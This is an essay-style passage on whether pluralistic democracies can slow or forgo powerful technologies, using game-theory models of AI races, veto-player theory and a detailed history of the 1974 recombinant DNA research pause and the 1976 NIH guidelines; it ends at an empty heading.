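# Democratic precedents for slowing or forgoing powerful technologies

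## What it means for a democracy to restrain a technology

Technological restraint is a decision or rule that slows, pauses, limits or ends a technology that someone had reason to pursue. People have long disagreed about whether democracies can do this. Most democracies are pluralistic, meaning that voters, courts, agencies, local governments, firms and civic groups hold power independently of one another, and no single office can order all of them to stop. A common argument is that such a society cannot slow a powerful technology, because some firm, agency or foreign rival will always press on. The argument now comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), but it applies to powerful technologies in general, so we can test it against the history of older ones. Four are especially relevant: nuclear power, recombinant DNA, human cloning and germline editing (changing the DNA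 of eggs, sperm or embryos).

### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version, the impossibility claim, is that a pluralistic system cannot restrain a valuable technology at all. The argument is that a firm that holds back loses ground to its rivals, so every firm presses on, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that stopping AI or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable", since other companies would build it nearly as fast.

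By September Amodei was urging AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. These endorsements do not refute the impossibility claim, because all the players in a prisoner's dilemma want the cooperative outcome, but wanting it does not bring it about.

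The impossibility claim is easy to confuse with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which Anders Sandberg discusses in *Differential Technology Development*. The conjecture holds that as long as scientific and technological effort continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. It covers dictatorships as much as democracies and sets no date, so a democracy could hold a technology back for sixty years without contradicting it.

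The more modest, comparative claim is that pluralistic systems restrain technologies less well than a single ruler would, a possibility that the philosopher Hans Jonas took seriously. Sandberg's review of past attempts at control, from margarine to nuclear weapons, lends it some support. Sandberg concludes that bans can work where there is a single point of decision and enforcement, and tend to fail where many regulators, developers or customers are involved. But a democracy can create a single point of decision, for example by giving one agency the sole power to license reactors, and an autocracy can lack one if its ministries work against each other. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists the early Soviet long-range missile force among the projects that bureaucratic infighting delayed.

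*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, but Forethought doubts that this would help much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, regulation could also slow separate projects, and competing companies have some incentive to scrutinise one another's systems. Merging could even make a pause less likely, because a government that had centralised AI development to beat China might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead.

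The remaining claim, about rivalry, is that a pluralistic system cannot restrain a technology while a foreign rival keeps developing it. On 15 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development because it would lose its edge to China. (A moratorium is a temporary stop, voluntary or legal, that should last until stated questions are answered.) He said companies that wanted to slow down were free to do so (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). President Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown and treated AI as a contest with China (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

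Congress has the power to pass a moratorium. Johnson objected to what would follow, in effect that restraint would do too much harm. Amodei objected in his January essay that restraint would instead achieve too little, because if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going and the technology would arrive anyway. Neither objection shows that a democracy "cannot" hold back.

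It is also less obvious than it sounds that a rival's progress is a reason to race. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, worked through some simple games between two players who each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. In a plain arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In the other games, building may destroy everything, which costs both players ten units. These are the payoffs to one player:

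| | Arms race | Even chance of destruction | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| You build, rival waits | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| You wait, rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If destruction is certain, waiting is always better. With an even chance of destruction, the best move is to copy the rival, so if both players wait, neither has a reason to start building. If *p* is the probability of destruction and the rival waits, building yields 9 − 20*p* and waiting yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and waiting yields −10. A player should therefore always build when *p* is below 45 per cent and never build when it is above 90 per cent. Grace says the numbers are invented, but they show that the rivalry claim depends on the stakes. For most civilian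 technologies the stakes are far lower than in any of these games, because a country that builds first does not take everything its neighbour owns.

The three versions need different evidence. One good counterexample refutes the impossibility claim but not the comparative claim, because democracies may sometimes succeed while autocracies succeed more often. Settling the comparative claim would require the records of both kinds of government, including failures, preferably on the same technology. Testing the rivalry claim requires a case in which a democracy held back while a capable rival wanted the technology and kept working on it. A case in which every capable country stopped at once, or no rival was interested, provides little evidence about that claim.

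### Forms and stages of restraint

In the essay *Paths Untaken*, Maas uses "restraint" for a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, which would exclude any temporary pause. Grace's notion of slowing down is wider. It includes a fall in the general speed of progress (for instance, when funding declines), a shift of effort towards less risky work, and a halt to some category of work until people are highly confident that it is safe. The wider sense suits the claim under test, which is that democracies cannot slow a technology.

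The lightest form of restraint is the voluntary pause, in which the people doing the work agree among themselves to stop. Anyone who breaks the agreement risks their reputation but not legal punishment. A funding rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids using public money for a named purpose. Sandberg cites the Dickey–Wicker amendment of 1996, which barred US federal funds from research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Privately funded research continued, and some US states funded the work themselves to keep it from moving abroad.

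A licensing burden leaves the technology legal but makes anyone who wants to use it obtain permits, pass safety reviews and answer objections. Each step takes time and money, and if the process becomes slow or uncertain enough, builders give up. This creates a de facto moratorium, a halt that no law orders. A mistaken belief that a technology is banned can have the same effect. By Maas's account, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

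A ban prohibits a technology, or one use of it, outright. The exact scope of a ban matters a good deal. A 1995 international protocol prohibited laser weapons that cause blindness, and Sandberg notes that weapons makers went on to develop lasers that only dazzle people. A phase-out is the planned closure of a technology already in use. It is probably the hardest form of restraint to carry out, because owners have invested in the equipment and customers rely on what it produces.

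Any of these can apply at different stages. Research finds out whether something can work, development turns the finding into a usable product, and deployment puts the product to use. Sandberg argues that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work openly in law-abiding institutions and want grants and prestige, and businesses avoid lawsuits. Criminals don't share these concerns, so drug production and use stayed widespread through decades of prohibition, while scientific research on the same drugs fell drastically.

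The stages also affect each other. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains how a rule that applies only to deployment can still slow development. Manufacturing usually gets cheaper with experience, and each doubling of the total ever built tends to cut the unit cost by a constant fraction. If that fraction is a fifth, four doublings reduce the cost to about 41 per cent of its starting level, but a rule that stops construction after one doubling leaves it at 80 per cent. The technology then looks expensive and unproven, so fewer people want to deploy it. AI Impacts found a similar loop in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. Opponents of experiments object that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but that evidence is missing partly because they have prevented even small experiments.

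### What counts as a precedent

Many technologies go unbuilt for mundane reasons, and counting all of them would make restraint look easy. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks only for cases in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on them. A somewhat looser version of this idea gives four tests, which concern demand, feasibility, motive and duration.

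Demand means that an identifiable person, firm or government wanted the technology, not just that it would have greatly benefited society. During the covid pandemic, trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have sped up vaccines and saved many thousands of lives, but AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of that value. The group considers this uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to question its own cases. Sandberg raises a similar doubt about human reproductive cloning, where restrictions appear to have succeeded simply because very few people wanted the technology.

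The technology must also have been feasible, or near enough that informed people expected it to work. Military weather control is a weak precedent on this count. Maas credits treaties with ending the American programmes of the Vietnam era, but Sandberg points out that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable at the time and that militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. However, people tend to assume that a technology nobody built could never have worked, and that governments would have raced for it otherwise. Maas thinks this leads historians to underestimate how often restraint has happened.

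A case passes the test of motive if concern about harm, and not cost alone, held the technology back. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, but Sandberg traces the ban largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. Cases that involve cost are harder to judge. Suppose a parliament forbids cargo airships after residents protest about the danger of crashes, but the only company designing one had closed a year earlier because trucks carried the same freight for a third of the price. The residents' fear was sincere, but the case fails because the airships would have stayed on the ground without the fear or the law. It would have passed if the company had closed because of the price of safety equipment that frightened residents had demanded, since their concern would then have stopped the airships by raising the cost.

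How long a restraint must last to count is a matter of judgement. One clearly long enough, cited by Grace, is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A pause of a few months can also count if it lasts until the people who called it have answers to their questions, or if it changes what they do afterwards. But the delay must be deliberate. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 and nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, but no one had decided to hold penicillin back.

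Researchers have not yet applied tests like these to most of the known candidates, including many on AI Impacts' list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and many of the roughly 160 that Maas has gathered.

### The four technologies

Grace lists all four among technologies that probably have substantial economic value but seem, because of safety or ethical concerns, to have advanced or spread much more slowly than they could have. This is a guess about each technology, and the tests above are a way to check it.

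A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a generator. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so a plant that loses its cooling can melt down and release radioactive material. People feared such accidents and also worried about waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years and the spread of materials for bombs.

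Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. They cut out a gene with enzymes, splice it into a small carrier molecule and put that into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Scientists can then study single genes or have bacteria make proteins such as insulin. The fear was that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

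Reproductive cloning means creating a baby with the nuclear genes of an existing person. The method that produced Dolly the sheep replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell, prompts the egg to divide and places the embryo in a womb. Most attempts in animals fail, many through miscarriage or early death. Apart from the physical danger, people feared for a child made as a copy of someone else.

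Germline editing usually relies on CRISPR, in which a short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell alters the sequence as it repairs the break. If a pregnancy follows, the child can carry the change in every cell and pass it on, which might spare a family an inherited disease. An error from a cut in the wrong place would pass to later generations too, and many people also feared that parents would move from preventing disease to choosing traits.

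## Theories of why divided power prevents restraint or produces it

### The case that divided power prevents restraint

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas asked what kind of government could hold back modern technology. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, explains that Jonas worried less about nuclear war than about slow ecological ruin from rising production, consumption and population. Jonas thought people's natural fear of violent death could usually keep them from nuclear war. Harm to people not yet born frightens them much less. He therefore doubted that people in comfortable countries would cut back voluntarily, and thought a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might become necessary.

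The political theorist Kerry Whiteside accused Jonas of ecoauthoritarianism and of comparing real democracies with an idealised communist state. Dinneen replies that Jonas did discuss the practical failings of actual communist states and meant his talk of tyranny as a warning. Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", imagining the worst outcomes to find out what we want to protect. On this reading, tyranny is one of those outcomes, and people who foresee it may accept limits while they still have a choice.

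The reading is plausible, but Jonas also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", so he still allows for tyranny if voters ignore the warning. A bigger problem is that the argument works only if the tyrant is both benevolent and well informed, and Dinneen wonders whether history has ever produced one. Benevolence matters because a tyrant who wants a dangerous technology can build it unopposed.

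Restraint can also fail among people who care about the future. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the value of the step and takes it if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so if the step is in fact harmful, most members will hold back but an unusually optimistic one may not. A larger group is more likely to include such a person. In the 1850s, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin decided that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

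If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and the errors in the actors' estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, at least one goes ahead about half the time, and with ten, about 82 per cent of the time.

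Actors who understand the problem can correct for it by requiring a margin of safety. Suppose the true values of possible steps also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two actors should then each go ahead only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and four actors only at 1 or more. The group can also decide together, by a vote or through an institution. One of their examples is the 1974 agreement among American microbiologists to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. National laws can also coordinate actors within a country, but each country can still go ahead alone.

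Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may support people who acted alone, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an internet forum, adds other examples, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and argues that pressure to conform already keeps most of us from acting alone. These examples bear on whether independent action does more good than harm, but they don't weaken the claim that such action is hard to stop, since Ellsberg and Tubman both succeeded against their government's wishes.

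Companies and governments also have selfish reasons to go ahead, which the unilateralist's curse leaves out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, competitors skimp on safety to go faster, and the danger can grow when they know more about each other's progress. For instance, a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a corner would put it in front. Based on this model, Roussel and colleagues also expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more competitors.

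In a Forethought analysis of a single Western AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that merging the competitors would reduce racing with China. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which would allow it to pause for a while near the end of development. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. More bureaucracy and less innovation in the merged project could also shorten the lead.

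They guess, with little confidence, that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and a small group could more easily use the AI to seize permanent control. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has a similar worry about international agreements to restrain AI, because many versions would also centralise its development. Jonas's proposal has the same weakness, since its results depend on who ends up in charge.

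### The case that divided power produces restraint

Political scientists have also studied governments that cannot act because too many people have to agree. In *Veto Players*, George Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The US constitution makes the president, the House of Representatives and the Senate veto players. In much of western Europe, the veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. Tsebelis argues that large policy changes become impossible when many veto players want very different things and each is internally united.

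Suppose reactor regulation is measured on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban), and current policy is at 2. Veto players accept a new policy only if it is closer to their ideal than the current one. A president whose ideal is 8 will accept anything stricter than 2. A senate whose ideal is 3 will accept only policies between 2 and 4, so if both must agree, the rules can't go beyond 4. Adding a house whose ideal is 5 makes no difference, because it would accept everything in that range. But if the house's ideal is 1, it will accept only looser rules, which the other two reject, and policy stays at 2. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart their ideals are.

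In *US debt*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) calls the American system a "vetocracy" because it lets many minorities block what the majority wants. Congress has two equally powerful chambers, and the courts and the states can also obstruct the majority. In a longer essay, Fukuyama adds that federal, state and local authorities often have power over the same matter, such as the disposal of toxic waste. The traditional British system is close to the other extreme. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can generally do what it likes until voters remove it, which is why people have called the system a "democratic dictatorship".

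Private citizens can have something close to a veto too. In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress let more people sue under new environmental and product safety laws, and relied on the courts to enforce them. Fukuyama, in *An Abundance Reading List*, notes that an environmental law in California gives all 40 million residents standing to sue over any project, public or private. Completing an electricity transmission line in the United States takes nearly ten years. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the same complaint about federal agencies and municipal governments.

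Fukuyama's main examples are things he thinks the country needs, like housing and power lines, but a lawsuit that can delay a power line can also delay a dangerous factory. The complaint about vetocracy is strong evidence against the claim that restraint is impossible, because people keep failing to build valuable things they very much want. It is weaker evidence that democracies restrain the right things. Someone who sues to stop a reactor may fear radiation or just dislike the view. Bostrom and colleagues point out that their mathematics also applies to blocking, with the sign reversed. If a project's true value is +1 and any of four actors can stop it, somebody wrongly stops it about half the time.

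Vetoes can also block restraint. Fukuyama lists railway regulation and workplace safety rules among the American measures that opponents checked or delayed. He also writes that the division of authority over finance among many federal agencies and state attorneys general made deregulation easy in the late 1990s, but new rules were much harder to introduce after the financial crisis.

Tsebelis argues that many veto players preserve whatever policy a country already has, which could help explain these cases. For example, Tsebelis expects divided government to keep budget deficits high in a country used to high ones, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland, whereas some economists have blamed divided government for causing deficits. The same should be true of technology. A divided legislature will struggle to stop people from building a machine that the law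 lets anyone build without asking, and it will also struggle to abolish a permit requirement that already exists, such as the ones France and the United States had for reactors.

Tsebelis also argues that judges and officials become more active and independent when legislators can't agree, presumably because nobody can easily overrule them. A divided country might therefore fail to pass a ban but still end up with strict rules from an agency or a court.

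### One willing actor or everyone's permission

The two cases are compatible because they apply to different kinds of technology. Suppose that ten people each decide independently about a project. If any of them can go ahead alone and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. Somebody therefore goes ahead 40 per cent of the time. If any of them can block the project instead, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, then 60 per cent is the chance that nobody blocks it. This is how likely the project is to go ahead in each case, compared with a country where one person decides:

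| | One person decides | Ten people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can go ahead alone | 5% | 40% |
| Anyone can block | 95% | 60% |

Dividing power makes the project eight times as likely if it needs only one willing actor, but more than a third less likely if it needs everyone's permission. So whether pluralistic systems are good or bad at restraint depends on the kind of technology.

One willing actor is enough to publish a secret. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues recount how the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and printed it because they thought nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy. Building a power station is closer to a project that any one of several actors can block, since different people control the site, the licence,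 the loan and the grid connection.

Many technologies combine the two kinds. If a project needs at least one of ten possible builders to want it and none of ten possible blockers to object, with the same 5 per cent chances as before, it goes ahead 24 per cent of the time (0.40 × 0.60). A country can also require a licence, so that a technology any one builder could have started now needs permission, provided that the country can find and stop people who build without one.

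These sums assume that the ten people decide independently. If they all read the same reports and always reach the same conclusion, they behave like one person, and the figures return to 5 and 95 per cent. Real groups are somewhere in between. The sums also cover only one decision. If the backers of a blocked project can apply again every year, with a fresh 60 per cent chance each time, they have a 94 per cent chance of approval within three years. Repeated attempts can also help opponents, who can keep trying to close a power station for as long as it runs, but they cannot undo the publication of a secret.

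How an industry is organised matters as well as how many firms it has. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes an imaginary AI industry with a single company at each of five stages: making the chips, writing the operating systems, collecting the data, training the models and adapting them for use. No company has a competitor to race against, but any of the five can slow the others down by refusing to cooperate, although probably none could stop them completely. If each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 23 per cent. If there are two companies at every stage, customers can turn to the second when the first refuses. Both companies at some stage would then have to refuse to slow the industry down, and the chance of that is only about 1 per cent. Power is more divided among ten companies than among five, but the ten-company industry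 is far less likely to slow down.

### When each country's choice depends on the other's

So far the actors have had fixed chances of going ahead or blocking. In a race, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The leaders of one put the risk of human extinction at 50 per cent if they build it first, 60 per cent if their rival does, and 10 per cent if neither country rushes. If humanity survives, the winner shapes the world order, or the two countries share that influence if neither rushed.

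Carlsmith doesn't put a value on these orders, but doing so makes it possible to solve the game. Let your own order be worth 1, your rival's order *v*, a shared order the midpoint (1 + *v*)/2, and extinction 0. If both countries rush, assume that each has an equal chance of being first. Your average payoffs are then:

| | Formula | If *v* = 0 | If *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
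| You rush, rival holds back | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You hold back, rival rushes | 0.4*v* | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both rush | 0.25 + 0.2*v* | 0.25 | 0.35 |

If your rival rushes, rushing is better for you too, even if you like your rival's order as much as your own. If your rival holds back, holding back is better for you when 0.45 + 0.45*v* is greater than 0.5, or when *v* is above about 0.11. Below that value the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since rushing is better for you whatever your rival does. Above it the game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice if you expect the others to cooperate. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together but can each catch a hare alone.

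At a value of 0.11, a government would prefer to rush while its rival waits only if it thought life under the rival's order was about a ninth as good as life under its own, counting extinction as zero. Some governments may believe this about their enemies, but it is an extreme view.

A stag hunt still requires trust. If *v* is 0.5, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If *v* is 0.2, it needs to be at least 84 per cent sure. This is why Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If each country expects the other to rush, both will rush, even though each would have preferred to wait if it had expected the other to wait.

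This example takes from Carlsmith the extinction risks and the idea that a shared order would be worth something between the other two. The numerical values, the exact midpoint and the equal odds are additions, as is the assumption that the rival sees a mirror image of the game, in which its own superintelligence would be the safer one. If both countries agreed that the rival's project was riskier, the rival would always prefer to wait if you did, because rushing alone would give it only 0.4.

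The result also depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk. If holding back reduced it only to 30 per cent, *v* would have to be above 0.43 for holding back to be the better choice when a rival does the same. Carlsmith also notes that two rushed projects might be more dangerous than one, since either could fail. With *v* at 0.5, if the risk when both rush rose above about 73 per cent, holding back would be the better choice even if the rival rushed.

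Even setting aside the practical barriers to restraining AI, Carlsmith does not conclude that it is a stag hunt in practice. A government that thinks the extinction risk is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does, and it won't want an agreement to slow down.

Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model in May 2026 to test whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that wins the race safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of the AI, both states lose *C*. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, whereas a pausing state takes full precautions and runs no such risk. A pause only delays development, so a state that pauses can still win later. When the states are equally capable and there is little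 uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Their formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, a state should pause if its rival does. Above the higher one, it should pause even if its rival races. For equally capable states the thresholds are:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
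|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), low uncertainty | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), higher uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. Above the higher threshold, both states pause without needing to trust each other. Both thresholds fall when winning matters less or when the states are less sure what it would take to win.

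The model is less favourable to restraint than Carlsmith's example, mainly because racing carries a 15 per cent risk instead of 50 per cent. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. If the winner takes all, a *C* of 1.6 is equivalent to a *v* of about 0.6, so a state will pause only if it thinks fairly well of life under its rival.

A gap in capability can also keep a race going. Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, with *W* at 1 and low uncertainty. The leader should then pause once *C* is above about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather do so safely. But the follower should keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6, because skipping precautions gives it the best chance of catching up. Between these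 values, it is rational for the leader to pause alone, but its pause does not stop the race.

A government's decision depends on how large it believes *C* to be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. Two of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters. There is good evidence that the public and many researchers are worried, but it shows less about the governments that would have to pause, and American leaders were still rejecting a moratorium in September 2026. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that competition still dominates.

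Their model also treats each state as a single actor, which leaves out most of what makes a country pluralistic. They acknowledge that an American government has to think about the next presidential election, so it may choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. Grace made a related point in TIME in 2023, that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but can matter a great deal to the researchers and investors who hope to become rich or famous. A country that would benefit from a pause could therefore end up racing if the people who gained from the race could go ahead without anyone else's permission.

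## The pause on recombinant DNA research

### From a conference vote to a worldwide pause

By the early 1970s, a laboratory with the right enzymes and some bacteria could splice genes without permission. Dividing power among laboratories should have made restraint very hard, since any one of them could go ahead alone. Yet in 1974 some of the scientists who had developed the technique asked colleagues everywhere to postpone part of the work, and apparently all of them did.

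The request for a pause began at the June 1973 Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, where several speakers reported that they could now join DNA from different sources. Most attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the Academy's president that the method might eventually create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked only for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if necessary.

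The academy put Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, in charge. Berg met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and on 26 July eleven scientists published an open letter in the journal *Science*. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. Both involved plasmids, small pieces of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome and copies independently.

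Type 1 experiments built plasmids that might give a strain of bacteria an antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability it lacked. They also included building plasmids that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combinations already existed in nature. Type 2 experiments joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Scientists usually grew the spliced DNA in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Genes from a tumour virus might therefore spread far beyond the laboratory.

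Research outside the pause could continue. Scientists who wanted to put ordinary animal genes into bacteria, as some had already done with frog genes, only had to weigh their plans carefully. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause therefore had a purpose and a rough end date from the start. The Berg letter acknowledged that the evidence was weak, describing the concern as based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile experiments.

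Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". No inspectors visited laboratories, so the phrase probably means that nobody published or reported a forbidden experiment.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

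In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries, joined by some lawyers, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants agreed to let most of the work proceed, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four levels. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke. At the highest, they passed through air locks, changed their clothes and showered on the way out.

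Agreement became easier when the participants realised that biologists could breed bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory. They thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They still wanted to defer a few kinds of work, including experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

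The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines. According to an NIH press release (1976), they took effect on 23 June 1976 in the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that the guidelines assigned each permitted *E. coli* experiment both a physical and a biological containment level.

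The physical containment levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant standard good practice in microbiology. P2 and P3 added increasingly strict barriers, such as safety cabinets and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building, so that air leaked in rather than out. P4 required an isolated facility designed for maximum containment.

The biological levels, EK1 to EK3, were based on how poorly the bacteria and the DNA they carried could survive outside the laboratory. EK1 used K12, an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in a healthy gut, and existing plasmids or viruses to carry the new genes. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the carrier, for example by making the bacteria need special nutrients, until laboratory tests showed that the carried genes would survive outside the laboratory no more than once in 100 million times. EK3 also required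 tests in animals, including humans or other primates, to confirm the result.

The protection from the two kinds of barrier multiplies. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand escapes from a safety cabinet and one in 100 million can pass on its new genes outside. If the two failures are independent, only one bacterium in 100 billion will do both.

For example, a biologist might want to cut up all the DNA of a chicken and put random pieces into *E. coli*. Scientists called this a "shotgun" experiment and worried that some unknown piece might be harmful. The guidelines assigned the experiment to P3 and EK2, but required fewer precautions when scientists knew more about the DNA. If the biologist first purified a single piece to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, either level could drop by one step, to P2 and EK2 or to P3 and EK1.

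Putting the three documents side by side shows how the pause turned into a system of permits:

| Experiment in *E. coli* | Berg letter, 1974 | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA from an animal virus | Defer | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened bacteria | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Random pieces of chicken DNA | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened bacteria | P3 and EK2 |
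| Random pieces of frog DNA | Weigh carefully | Low-risk laboratory, safest bacteria available | P2 and EK2 |
| Gene for botulinum toxin | Defer | Defer | Defer |

The chicken experiment therefore became harder to do after the pause than during it. Nobody with an NIH grant could start it until the agency had certified a weakened strain. By January 1977 it had certified only one, which could be used with either of two plasmids, and a weakened virus that could also carry genes. Experiments with random pieces of DNA from adult monkeys or humans required either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. Because no one had submitted an EK3 system, in practice only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do them. For a while, some work that the guidelines permitted was under a de facto moratorium.

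### Why scientists complied

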